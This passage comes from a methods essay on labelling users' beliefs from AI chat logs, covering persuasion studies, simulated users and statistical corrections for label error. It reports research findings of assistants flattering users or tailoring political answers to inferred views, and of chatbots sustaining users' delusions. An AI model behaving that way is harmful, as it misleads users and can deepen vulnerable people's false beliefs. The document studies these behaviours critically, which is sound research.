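| No change for anyone | – | about 22.6 | 15.7 |

The errors are nearly as large as the standard deviation of the changes (22.4 points), although the correlations look respectable. By average absolute error, only GPT-4o clearly beats predicting no change for everyone, and Llama does worse. Llama ranks people fairly well but predicts changes of the wrong size. Rescaling its predictions with data from other participants could lower its RMSE to about 20.

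A more serious gap in the published comparison is that it has no baseline that uses only the first rating. If the two ratings correlated at 0.70, a formula that ignored the conversation and moved everyone part of the way towards the average would predict changes that correlate with the actual ones at 0.39. That is about as good as DeepSeek and not far behind the other models. Shen and colleagues conclude that the content of the conversation carries meaningful information about change. That may be true, but the models also saw the first rating, so the correlations don't show how much the conversation improved their predictions. Running the models again with the rating and no transcript would be an inexpensive way to show how much the transcript adds.

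Noise in the ratings can make the models look less accurate than they are. If the measured changes had a reliability of 0.33, the estimates of a judge who knew everyone's true change, but not their first rating, would correlate with the measured changes at only 0.58. A correlation of 0.46 would then be fairly close to the maximum.

Giving the models each person's demographics and personality scores made little difference, except for DeepSeek, whose correlation rose to 0.42. All four models did worst, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.34, when the assistant had used personal details for a helpful aim. These models are old as of late 2026, and Shen and colleagues tested nothing newer on this task, so the figures are a poor guide to what current models could do.

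### Change in the text and change in the ratings

An annotator or model usually has no rating of the user's belief from before the conversation, so it has to infer any change from the user's words. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, measured change using both ratings and words. They had 403 American adults debate GPT-4o for three rounds, on either government surveillance or whether social media makes people stupid. The chatbot always argued against the participant's initial rating. They told half the participants that the chatbot was American and half that it was Chinese, which made no detectable difference to how much participants changed their views.

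On a scale where 100 means full agreement with the chatbot's side, average ratings rose from 25.4 before the debate to 35.8 after it. Some of this rise is probably regression to the mean, because everyone started on the opposite side from the chatbot by design. There was no control conversation to show how much. If the rating scale had a reliability of 0.80 and scores regressed towards the midpoint, ratings would have risen by about 5 points without any persuasion, roughly half of the observed rise. With a reliability of 0.90, regression would account for about a quarter of the rise.

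Liu and colleagues then measured the stance in each of the participants' 1,209 messages in three ways. GPT-5.5 rated how far each message agreed with the statement. For the other two measures, they used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a sentence's meaning, to calculate where each sentence fell on a line between the statement and its opposite. One embedding model had been trained to distinguish stances, and the other was a general one from OpenAI.

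Across messages, GPT-5.5's ratings correlated at 0.55 with the stance-trained embeddings and 0.65 with OpenAI's, and the two embedding measures correlated at 0.73 with each other. The researchers also compared each person's movement between the first and third messages with the change in that person's own rating. Only GPT-5.5's measure had a significant relationship with self-reported change, even though the two embedding measures agreed best with each other. The researchers call that relationship modest. In a sample of 403, any correlation above about 0.10 is significant, so this is weak support for using such a measure to decide whether a particular user changed their mind.

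Noise may be partly responsible. If the change in text and the change in ratings each had a reliability of 0.33, they would correlate at only 0.33 even if the true changes behind them were identical. The two measures also cover different periods, since participants gave ratings before and after the whole debate, while the text measure starts with their first message.

Text-based estimates of belief change also differed between the two topics, although the self-reported changes were equivalent. On GPT-5.5's scale, people debating social media moved about 23 points towards the chatbot between the first and third messages, compared with about 14 for those debating surveillance. An analyst with only the transcripts would have concluded that people are harder to persuade about surveillance, when they may only have been slower to concede in writing. *To Manipulate or Not* (2026) makes a similar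 distinction in debates between AI agents, where an agent can accept a particular argument without changing its rating of the whole proposition to the same extent.

Changes in vocabulary can also look like changes in belief when the measures are simple. An automatic classifier's "toxicity" scores for messages about social media fell sharply over the three rounds. The decline vanished when Liu and colleagues replaced words from the debate topic, such as "stupid", with neutral ones. The scores had fallen only because people stopped repeating the statement under debate.

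GPT-5.5 received one message at a time, without the chatbot's arguments, so it could not infer that someone had changed their mind just because an argument was strong. Annotators who read a whole chat looking for change risk making that mistake. But GPT-5.5 also couldn't interpret messages that depend on the chatbot's reply, such as "I agree with your second point".

### Why unaligned scales inflate the correlation

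Liu and colleagues warn that their text measures would have looked much better if they had left the scales as they were, with 100 meaning agreement with the statement. The chatbot pushed opponents of the statement toward agreement and supporters toward disagreement, so message scores and self-ratings both tended to rise for opponents and fall for supporters. Pooling the two groups produces a correlation between the two measures that comes from the chatbot's instructions.

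Suppose that half the participants are opponents and half are supporters. In each half, ratings move towards the chatbot by an average of 10 points, with a standard deviation of 15, and the stance in the text moves by an average of 20, with a standard deviation of 25. Suppose also that the two are unrelated within each half, so the text gives no clue about who changed most. On the original scale, the averages are +10 and +20 for opponents and −10 and −20 for supporters, and the pooled correlation is

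(10 × 20)/√((15² + 10²)(25² + 20²)) = 0.35

The correlation is zero once the researcher reverses the supporters' scores so that positive numbers always mean movement towards the chatbot. Any study in which an AI argues against each user's starting view can produce this artefact, so readers should check how the researchers coded the scores before accepting a correlation as evidence that labels track belief change.

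### Asking after every turn

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate a proposition before a debate with GPT-5, after each of GPT-5's messages, and again at the end. Ratings taken only before and after a debate can't show when a person changed their mind, or whether they changed it back. The researchers' system, PersuasionTrace, has covered 255 debates, some by voice and some about decisions in the participants' own lives, such as whether to leave a job.

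In 84 debates about whether social media are making people stupid, the researchers found two patterns. In 44, people barely moved, ending about 0.04 of the scale closer to GPT-5's side. In the other 40, people moved a lot early on, then drifted partway back, and ended 0.44 closer. A label based on the middle of one of those 40 conversations would overstate the lasting effect.

The two groups are less distinct than they sound. Moore and colleagues used a method that divides people into as many clusters as the researcher chooses, and they acknowledge that the clusters mostly reflect how far people moved overall. Regression to the mean would also produce an early shift, because the unusual error in a first rating disappears at the second. It couldn't account for a shift of almost half the scale, but it could exaggerate the contrast between the first turn and later ones.

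In their well-designed control condition, participants repeatedly rated one proposition while discussing an unrelated one, such as whether dogs are better than cats, so any change in the ratings must come from noise, regression to the mean or the repeated questioning. Persuasion was significantly greater in the real debates than in the control. But the control included only nine conversations, too few to estimate those other effects with any precision.

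Repeatedly asking people to rate a belief can alter their answers. Moore and colleagues note that it may encourage people to stick to one number. It could also encourage them to change their ratings, since seeing a scale after every message reminds them that someone expects them to change. The questions may also affect what people write, just as a question before the chat can. Researchers could measure these effects by randomly assigning some people to give ratings after every turn and others only at the beginning and end.

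Asking people afterwards how much they changed can give different results from comparing their answers before and after. *Agreement between pre-post measures of change and transition ratings* compared the two methods in patients. For physical functioning, the average improvement was about the same whether it came from before-and-after scores or from patients' direct ratings of their own change (0.70 and 0.71 in standardized units). For sleep, direct ratings gave a smaller improvement (0.28 compared with 0.41). Direct ratings of opinion change have a further problem, which Moore and colleagues call response substitution. If asked whether a chat about rent control changed their mind, someone who dislikes the policy may say it made them more opposed, because that is the closest available answer to "I'm against it". It is better to ask people what they think now and what they would have thought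 without the conversation.

### Simulated users as substitutes for people

Recruiting people is slow and expensive, so researchers often have one language model try to persuade another that is playing a user. The simulated user can report its "belief" after every turn without getting tired or suspicious. The results apply to people only if these reported beliefs change as people's beliefs do.

Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, tested this with newer models than those in the PUPPET study, although their participants read comments rather than chatting. In the study, 391 people in Britain rated their views on a universal basic income, penalty shoot-outs and weight-loss drugs on a five-point scale before and after reading three Reddit comments on each topic. Six models then simulated each participant using that person's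 real starting view, demographics and personality scores.

Five of the six models showed no significant bias in the average final view, partly because individual errors cancelled out. GPT-5-Mini had the smallest average bias (0.01 points) but the second-largest typical error for an individual (0.82 points). Gemini 3 Flash had the smallest individual error (0.64), followed by Claude Opus 4.6 (0.68) and GPT-5.2 (0.73).

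Most participants who read the comments kept exactly the view they had started with, and those who changed tended to change a lot, whereas the models made small changes more often. The models were also no better than chance at predicting which comments a participant would find convincing. A model with the same tendencies, if used as an annotator, would record small changes in belief after almost every argument and miss the occasional large one.

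When Pohl and colleagues had six models predict the starting views from demographics and personality, all six got the distribution of views wrong, and their predictions of the final views also became significantly biased. In a long simulated conversation, each turn starts from the model's own previous answer, so errors can accumulate even if the first answer came from a real person.

Moore and colleagues tested simulated users with a "persuader" that only repeated, every turn, that a proposition was true (or false). They ranked it against five leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, by how far each moved simulated users on 27 propositions. The repeater came second of six when an ordinary language model played the user, and first when the language model also had a description of how the user's beliefs fit together. In one case, repetition moved the simulated user by 0.89 of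 the scale, while GPT-5's arguments moved it by 0.003.

The repeater came last against a third kind of simulated user, which Moore and colleagues built around a Bayesian network, a set of linked beliefs with a probability for each. For example, the belief that short videos reduce attention spans affects the belief that social media are making people stupid. A language model splits each incoming message into separate claims, a fixed rule raises or lowers the probabilities, and the language model writes a reply that fits them. This kind of user also responded more evenly to arguments for and against a proposition. The distances it moved in response to each differed by an average of 0.08 of the scale, compared with 0.15 and 0.24 for the other two kinds. In one lopsided case, a simulated user went from 0.01 to 0.93 in favour of restoring felons' right to vote, but stayed at 0.99 when the persuader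 argued against it.

These results are good evidence against using ordinary simulated users to rank persuaders, but weaker evidence that the structured user resembles a person. The structured user's rule gives a message more force the more it appeals to logic, emotion or authority. Bare repetition does almost none of these, so the repeater was almost certain to come last. The structured user's conversations scored about as human-like as real ones (81 and 80 out of 100, compared with about 64 for the other two), but the scores came from another language model.

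The three simulated users were compared with real people's belief changes on only one proposition, and their errors were nearly identical, between 0.143 and 0.145. Using one real person's outcome to predict that of another who had started with similar beliefs gave an error of 0.151. Because every simulator outperformed a real person on this test, the results can't show which simulator is most like one. Having the repeater debate a few hundred real people and measuring how far their beliefs move would be more informative.

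## Using belief labels in evaluations of AI systems

Evaluators of AI systems usually want belief labels in order to answer another question, such as whether an assistant tailors its answers to what users already think, how many users hold a dangerous false belief, or how such a belief grows over a long conversation. Errors in the labels affect all of these results. They often make a real difference look smaller, but they can also make a difference appear where none exists.

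### Comparing believers with non-believers

Suppose an assistant endorses the claim that rent control cuts supply in 70% of its chats with people who believe it, and in 40% of its chats with people who don't. The gap of 30 percentage points shows how much the assistant adapts to its users. An evaluator who can't observe the beliefs has to sort users by label instead. If half the users are believers and the labels are right for 80% of each group, a fifth of the users in each labelled group belong in the other one. The assistant then appears to endorse the claim for

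0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40% = 64% of labelled believers

0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 70% = 46% of labelled non-believers

and the gap falls to 18 points. Detecting a gap of that size takes almost three times as many chats as detecting the real one.

In general, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by (a + c − 1), where a is the share of labelled believers who really believe the claim and c is the share of labelled non-believers who really don't. Here the multiplier is 0.6. Labels of the same quality understate the gap much more when a belief is uncommon. If only 10% of users believe the claim, a falls to 0.31 and the measured gap shrinks to about 8 points, so an evaluator could easily conclude that the assistant treats believers and non-believers alike.

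An evaluator who knows a and c can divide 18 by 0.6 and recover the 30 points. This works only if the labelling errors are unrelated to what the assistant said.

### How errors create a gap

Labels based on the whole chat often fail that condition, because users respond to what the assistant has said. Suppose now that the assistant ignores users' beliefs and endorses the claim in half its chats with each group. Many users answer "OK, that makes sense" either way, and the labeller takes this as agreement. In 400 chats, the results might be:

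| | Assistant endorsed the claim | Assistant disputed the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Believers labelled as believers | 90 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Non-believers labelled as believers | 30 of 100 | 10 of 100 |

The labels are still 80% accurate in each group, but the assistant endorsed the claim to 120 of the 200 labelled believers (60%) and only 80 of the 200 labelled non-believers (40%). The evaluator therefore finds a gap of 20 percentage points, even though the assistant treats everyone the same.

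The simplest precaution is to label the user's belief using only the messages sent before the assistant's first reply. These messages contain less evidence, so the labels will probably be less accurate and real gaps will appear even smaller. But underestimating a real gap is usually easier to correct than finding one that doesn't exist.

Guessing a user's belief from their group causes a related problem. Suppose half the users are landlords and half are tenants, and 70% of the landlords but only 30% of the tenants believe a claim. The assistant endorses the claim to 70% of landlords and 40% of tenants, regardless of what each user believes. A labeller who calls every landlord a believer and every tenant a non-believer is right 70% of the time and finds a 30-point gap in endorsement between believers and non-believers. The true gap is 12 points, and it comes entirely from the assistant treating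 landlords and tenants differently.

An evaluator can avoid both problems by assigning beliefs to scripted users. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems and randomly assigned each user a political identity. The user revealed it in small talk, asked a political question and pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT mirrored every user's position, and Google's Gemma refused to take a position with anyone. Claude answered 35% of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else. Timoneda counted refusals as results; discarding them would have hidden these patterns in Gemma and Claude.

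Random assignment removes errors in grouping users by belief, although language models still judged the answers. It also limits the conclusions to users who reveal their views. Scripted users can't show what real users would come to believe, and simulated users are a doubtful substitute for people.

### When the assistant does the inferring

An assistant that tailors an answer to a view the user hasn't stated has to infer that view, and it can infer wrongly. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested such inferences with 38 American college students, who sent a chatbot an average of 90 messages each over two weeks. The researchers gave each student's chat history to Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini and asked both models to guess the student's politics. The students rated Claude's guesses at least somewhat accurate in 45% of cases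 and GPT's in 71%.

The models also explained a possible government policy on each of ten subjects, such as immigration and taxes, once with the student's history and once without. The students saw both explanations in random order and rated how closely each matched their own views on a four-point scale. On average, access to the history made no significant difference. The match improved only when the model had inferred the student's politics accurately. Explanations were rated about 0.4 points closer for Claude and 0.25 points closer for GPT when the model's guess was "very accurate" than when it declined to guess.

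These estimates are fragile, partly because the sample has only 38 students. The same students also rated both the guesses and the explanations, and a student whose views are close to a model's usual output might rate both highly. The published regression has no separate term for accuracy to account for this. A vague guess that someone leans liberal could also have seemed accurate to many of the students, since 17 of the 38 called themselves liberal or very liberal. Still, the result is plausible, and it suggests that an average over all users can hide tailoring that affects only the users whose views the model has inferred correctly.

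Some flattery doesn't depend on inferring anything about the user. Jain and colleagues also asked models for advice on situations in which Reddit users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. Llama 4 Scout was 15 percentage points more likely to find no fault with that person when first given long, artificial conversations with no information about the user. A test like this doesn't need belief labels.

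### Counting rare beliefs

Label errors can badly distort counts of rare beliefs. Suppose 1% of 100,000 users hold a dangerous delusion, and a labeller has a sensitivity (recall) of 80% and a specificity of 98%. It correctly flags 800 of the 1,000 users who hold the delusion and wrongly flags 1,980 (2%) of the 99,000 who don't. The flagged users make up 2.8% of all users, nearly three times the true share, and only 29% of them hold the delusion.

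If θ is the true share, the flagged share is

p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978:

θ = (p + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is 0.0078/0.78, or 1%. The correction adjusts the total but doesn't identify which flags are wrong, so it doesn't justify acting on a particular user's label.

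*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, with a confidence interval, whenever a language model does the judging. In one of its examples, the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, so it would report a rate of 30% even if the true rate were zero.

The interval matters because small errors in specificity have large effects. If an evaluator estimates a specificity of 98% from 200 people without the delusion, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points. If the true specificity were 99%, the corrected share would be 2.3% instead of 1%, and if it were 97%, the corrected share would be slightly below zero. For beliefs this rare, the evaluator needs either thousands of checked negatives or people to read every flagged chat, as the researchers did for suicidal and violent thoughts in the chat-log study described earlier.

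The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect labeller and 0 for one that guesses at random. When J is 0.3, an error of one percentage point in the flagged share becomes an error of more than three percentage points in the corrected share.

### Comparing two assistants

Using the same labeller error rates to correct the results for two assistants can bias the comparison between them. Suppose each assistant leaves 10% of its users with a certain false belief. The labeller's sensitivity is 80% for both, but its specificity is 98% for the first and 93% for the second, whose friendlier tone draws more polite agreement. The labeller flags 9.8% of the first assistant's users and 14.3% of the second's. If the evaluator corrects both figures with the first assistant's error rates, they become 10% and 15.8%. The correction widens the gap from 4.5 to 5.8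 percentage points, although the true rates are equal.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem when language models judged whether other models' exam answers were correct. One judge had a J of 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's answers to biology questions but only 0.09 on Gemma 3's, barely better than guessing. In one biology comparison, correcting with shared error rates produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. In simulations where J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction gave worse results than no correction. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference between them, before relying on corrected comparisons.

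The problem is worse if each assistant labels its own users. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) had four open models judge whether a simulated user was delusional before replying to them. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62% of the turns without delusions, while OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the turns with them. If an evaluator used these labels to compare delusion rates between assistants, the differences would mostly reflect how each model labels users, not how many turns contained delusions.

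### Modelling how delusions persist

Some studies follow labels from message to message. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) investigated whether chatbots merely echo users' delusions or also reinforce them, using the logs of the 19 people in the chat-log study. A language model labelled each of 390,447 messages and flagged 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' as endorsing a delusion.

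In their statistical model, each flagged message raises the log-odds that later messages will be flagged, and this effect fades at a steady rate. For a user's message, the equation is

log-odds = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂

where z₁ adds up what remains of the effects of the chatbot's earlier flagged messages, z₂ does the same for the user's own, and β₁ and β₂ are the strengths of the two effects. A similar equation predicts the chatbot's messages.

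| Influence | Strength (β) | Half-life in turns | Average effect on log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on self | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on self | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

The model fitted the data much better when it included the chatbot's influence on the user. Mehta and colleagues conclude that users set off sharp, brief increases in delusional content and that chatbots sustain it, mainly by staying consistent with their own earlier messages. They suggest testing whether a chatbot can recover after a bad reply, which seems worthwhile even if the exact estimates turn out to be wrong.

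The labels for user messages had a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 0.80 against the majority view of three people, who agreed moderately with each other (kappa of 0.53). At that precision, about 9,200 of the 27,677 flagged user messages don't endorse a delusion. The precision and recall are also very uncertain. They match the earlier study's 20-message check if the classifier found 8 of 10 delusional messages and wrongly flagged 4 others, and finding 8 of 10 is compatible with a true recall anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Half the messages in that check were chosen because the classifier had already flagged them, so recall on ordinary messages is probably below 0.80.

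Label errors could make a chatbot seem to influence users' beliefs more than it does. The classifier's input included the three messages before each one it labelled, so a chatbot's delusional claim could lead it to label an ambiguous reply such as "yes, exactly" as delusional too. Suppose users endorse delusions in 15% of their messages, whatever the chatbot says. Suppose also that the classifier detects 80% of these but wrongly flags 12% of the other messages after a delusional chatbot message and 4% otherwise. A delusional chatbot message would then seem to raise the log-odds that the next user message is flagged by 0.45, despite having no effect on what users believe. The fitted model's estimate is only slightly more, about 0.53, once the model includes the fading influence of the first turn.

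Missed delusions can also make a chatbot look more influential than it is. If the classifier misses a user's earlier delusional message but flags the chatbot's echo of it, the echo will help predict the user's next message even if it had no effect on the user. A classifier may also mislabel a long piece of fiction as sincere belief across dozens of messages, and the statistical model will count that run of errors as lasting influence.

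Random errors would instead generally make influence look weaker, so the overall bias is unclear. Researchers could check how much seeing the chatbot's turns affects the results by relabelling a sample of user messages with those turns hidden and fitting the model again.

Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that they modeled the labels as free of error, and that the labels describe the content of messages rather than people's beliefs. They advise against using the labels for diagnosis, clinical triage or automated enforcement. Their sample consists of people who had reported harm, and they did not experimentally vary the chatbots' responses, so better labels alone wouldn't establish that chatbots cause delusions to persist.

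### Correcting the total with a validation sample

A random validation sample lets an evaluator correct a total without assuming anything about how the labeller makes mistakes. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take the average label across all the chats and subtract the average error found in the sample:

corrected share = labelled share overall − (labelled share in sample − self-reported share in sample)

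Suppose a model labels 42% of all users as believing that rent control cuts supply. In the validation sample, it labels 41% of users as believers, but 33% say they believe the claim. The corrected share is 42% − (41% − 33%) = 34%.

The precision of the estimate depends on the number of chats and the kinds of error the model makes. Suppose there are 20,000 chats without self-reports and a validation sample of 400 users. In that sample, the model wrongly labels 50 people as believers and misses 18 actual believers. With these numbers, the available methods compare as follows.

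| Method | Estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 42% | ±0.7 points |
| Self-reports alone | 33% | ±4.6 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 34.5% | ±5.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 34% | ±4.0 points |
| PPI++ | 33.6% | ±3.5 points |

Using the labels alone gives by far the narrowest margin of error, but the estimate is about eight points too high. The Rogan–Gladen correction removes this bias but is less precise here than ignoring the labels. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. Rogan–Gladen is still useful when the validation sample comes from a population with a different share of believers, provided that sensitivity and specificity are the same in both populations.

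Poor labels can make prediction-powered inference less precise than the self-reports alone. In this example, that happens if fewer than about 78% of the labels match users' answers. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by adjusting how much weight the labels get:

corrected share = self-reported share in sample + λ × (labelled share overall − labelled share in sample)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the labels, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. The best value here is about 0.6.

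### Correcting comparisons

Evaluators often want to know how beliefs vary with something else, such as a user's country. For this, Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed design-based supervised learning. A program first predicts everyone's answer from their label and other information. Each person in the validation sample then gets a corrected value:

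corrected value = prediction + (answer − prediction)/π

where π is the person's chance of being in the sample. Everybody else keeps the prediction. If π is 0.02, someone with a prediction of 0 who reports believing the claim (an answer of 1) gets a value of 50. That makes no sense as a description of one person, but each sampled user stands for 50 users, so the errors cancel on average. The researcher then analyses the corrected values as if they were ordinary answers.

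The correction can matter even when labels are quite accurate. In one of Egami and colleagues' simulations, the labels were 90% accurate, yet uncorrected 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

The test for tailored answers, however, uses the belief label to define the groups rather than the outcome. The 2023 method doesn't cover this use, but a more general version from 2024 does, according to the lecture slides *LLMs for Social Science*.

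Egami and colleagues' method requires the researcher to know each document's chance of selection. This is easy when experts do the checking, because they can label every document selected, but users asked to report their own beliefs may not answer. If the researcher invites 1,000 users and 400 answer, the researcher knows each user's chance of being invited but not their chance of answering. If users who hold the belief are more likely to answer, both this method and prediction-powered inference will correct towards the wrong number. Both will also reproduce any errors in the self-reports.

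### Results that depend on the labelling model

The choice of labelling model can also change an evaluation's conclusion. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had 18 language models repeat 37 labelling tasks from published social science, including stance detection. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses with the models' labels and compared the conclusions with those from human labels. Labels from the best models led to a different conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses, and labels from the smallest models did so for about 50%, close to the 53% for random labels.

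This standard is strict, because if human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and a model's labels give 0.06, the conclusion counts as wrong even though the estimates may be almost identical. But conclusions also often differed well away from the significance threshold, and 4% to 16% of real effects came out significant in the opposite direction. The best model in the study was GPT-4o, so current models may do better. Greater accuracy may not be enough, though, since labels for one task reached an F-score of 93 and still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. A few errors can change the conclusion if they mostly fall on one of the groups being compared.

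The choice of model and prompt also leaves room for abuse. Baumann and colleagues found that for 94% of the hypotheses with no real effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant result. The figure was still about 70% when they considered only the seven best models. They therefore recommend registering the models and prompts in advance and reporting results from every combination tried.

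Correcting the labels with methods such as design-based supervised learning reduced false positives to the intended level, but increased the share of real effects missed by up to 60 percentage points. Using 100 human labels and no model labels kept false positives to about 10%. For a surprising claim, a small set of reliable answers may be better evidence than a very large set of model labels.

### Asking the user, inferring, or labelling only what was said

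The same is often true of self-reports. However many chats a model labels, the labels can multiply the effective number of self-reports by at most 1/(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between labels and answers. In the worked example, r is about 0.65, so the limit is 1.7. Labelling 20,000 chats makes the 400 answers about as informative as 680, so an evaluator who can reach another 280 users could ask them instead. The limit rises from 1.1 when r is 0.3 to 5.3 when r is 0.9, which might well justify the labelling.

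Evaluators should always ask users what they believe when the result concerns particular people, such as whether a reply misled a given user, or when someone will act on the label. They should also ask when most chats contain no evidence of the belief, because the model would otherwise guess it from the user's group. An assistant that needs to know can ask during the chat. Asking "Is that your own view, or is it for the class?" would have settled much of the disagreement about the rent-control user.

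Inferring beliefs makes most sense for estimating totals across many chats when a good validation sample is available. Without one, as with old or anonymous logs, it is safer to label only the stances users express. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) took this approach with 4.30 million public conversations. Two language models read the users' messages but not the assistants' replies, and recorded an ideology only when the user's own words revealed one. Political content appeared in 3.9% of conversations, mostly as requests for information or for help with writing and documents. Zu warns against treating such chats as ready-made data on attitudes.

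In one of Zu's findings, American users' political messages expressed more opinions, and more extreme ones, after the Associated Press called the 2024 US presidential election for Donald Trump. This is a fairly clear finding about what people wrote, but an analyst who treated the labels as beliefs might conclude that Americans' views had suddenly become more extreme. People with strong views may instead have become more likely to voice them.

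### What a report should disclose

Readers can judge a result based on belief labels only if the report includes:

- the exact proposition, the scale, and the moment in the chat that the label describes
- which messages the labeller saw, and whether they included the assistant's replies
- every model, prompt and cut-off the researchers tried, with the result from each
- how many chats received "no evidence" or a refusal, and how the analysis treated them
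- how the researchers drew the validation sample, how many users they invited and how many answered
- the number of correct and incorrect labels of each kind, separately for every group or AI system in the comparison
- the raw and corrected results, with confidence intervals

Researchers who claim that a model can predict people's answers from their text should also report whether the model could have seen those answers in training. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, hold that conclusions about prediction are valid only if there is no such leakage. The risk is particularly high with public debates and published surveys.

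For the worked example, the main result could read: "The model labelled 42% of 20,000 users as believing that rent control reduces supply. We invited 1,000 other randomly chosen users to report their belief, and 400 did. The model wrongly labelled 50 of them as believers and missed 18 actual believers. Our corrected estimate is 34%, plus or minus 4 points, assuming that those who answered resemble those who didn't."
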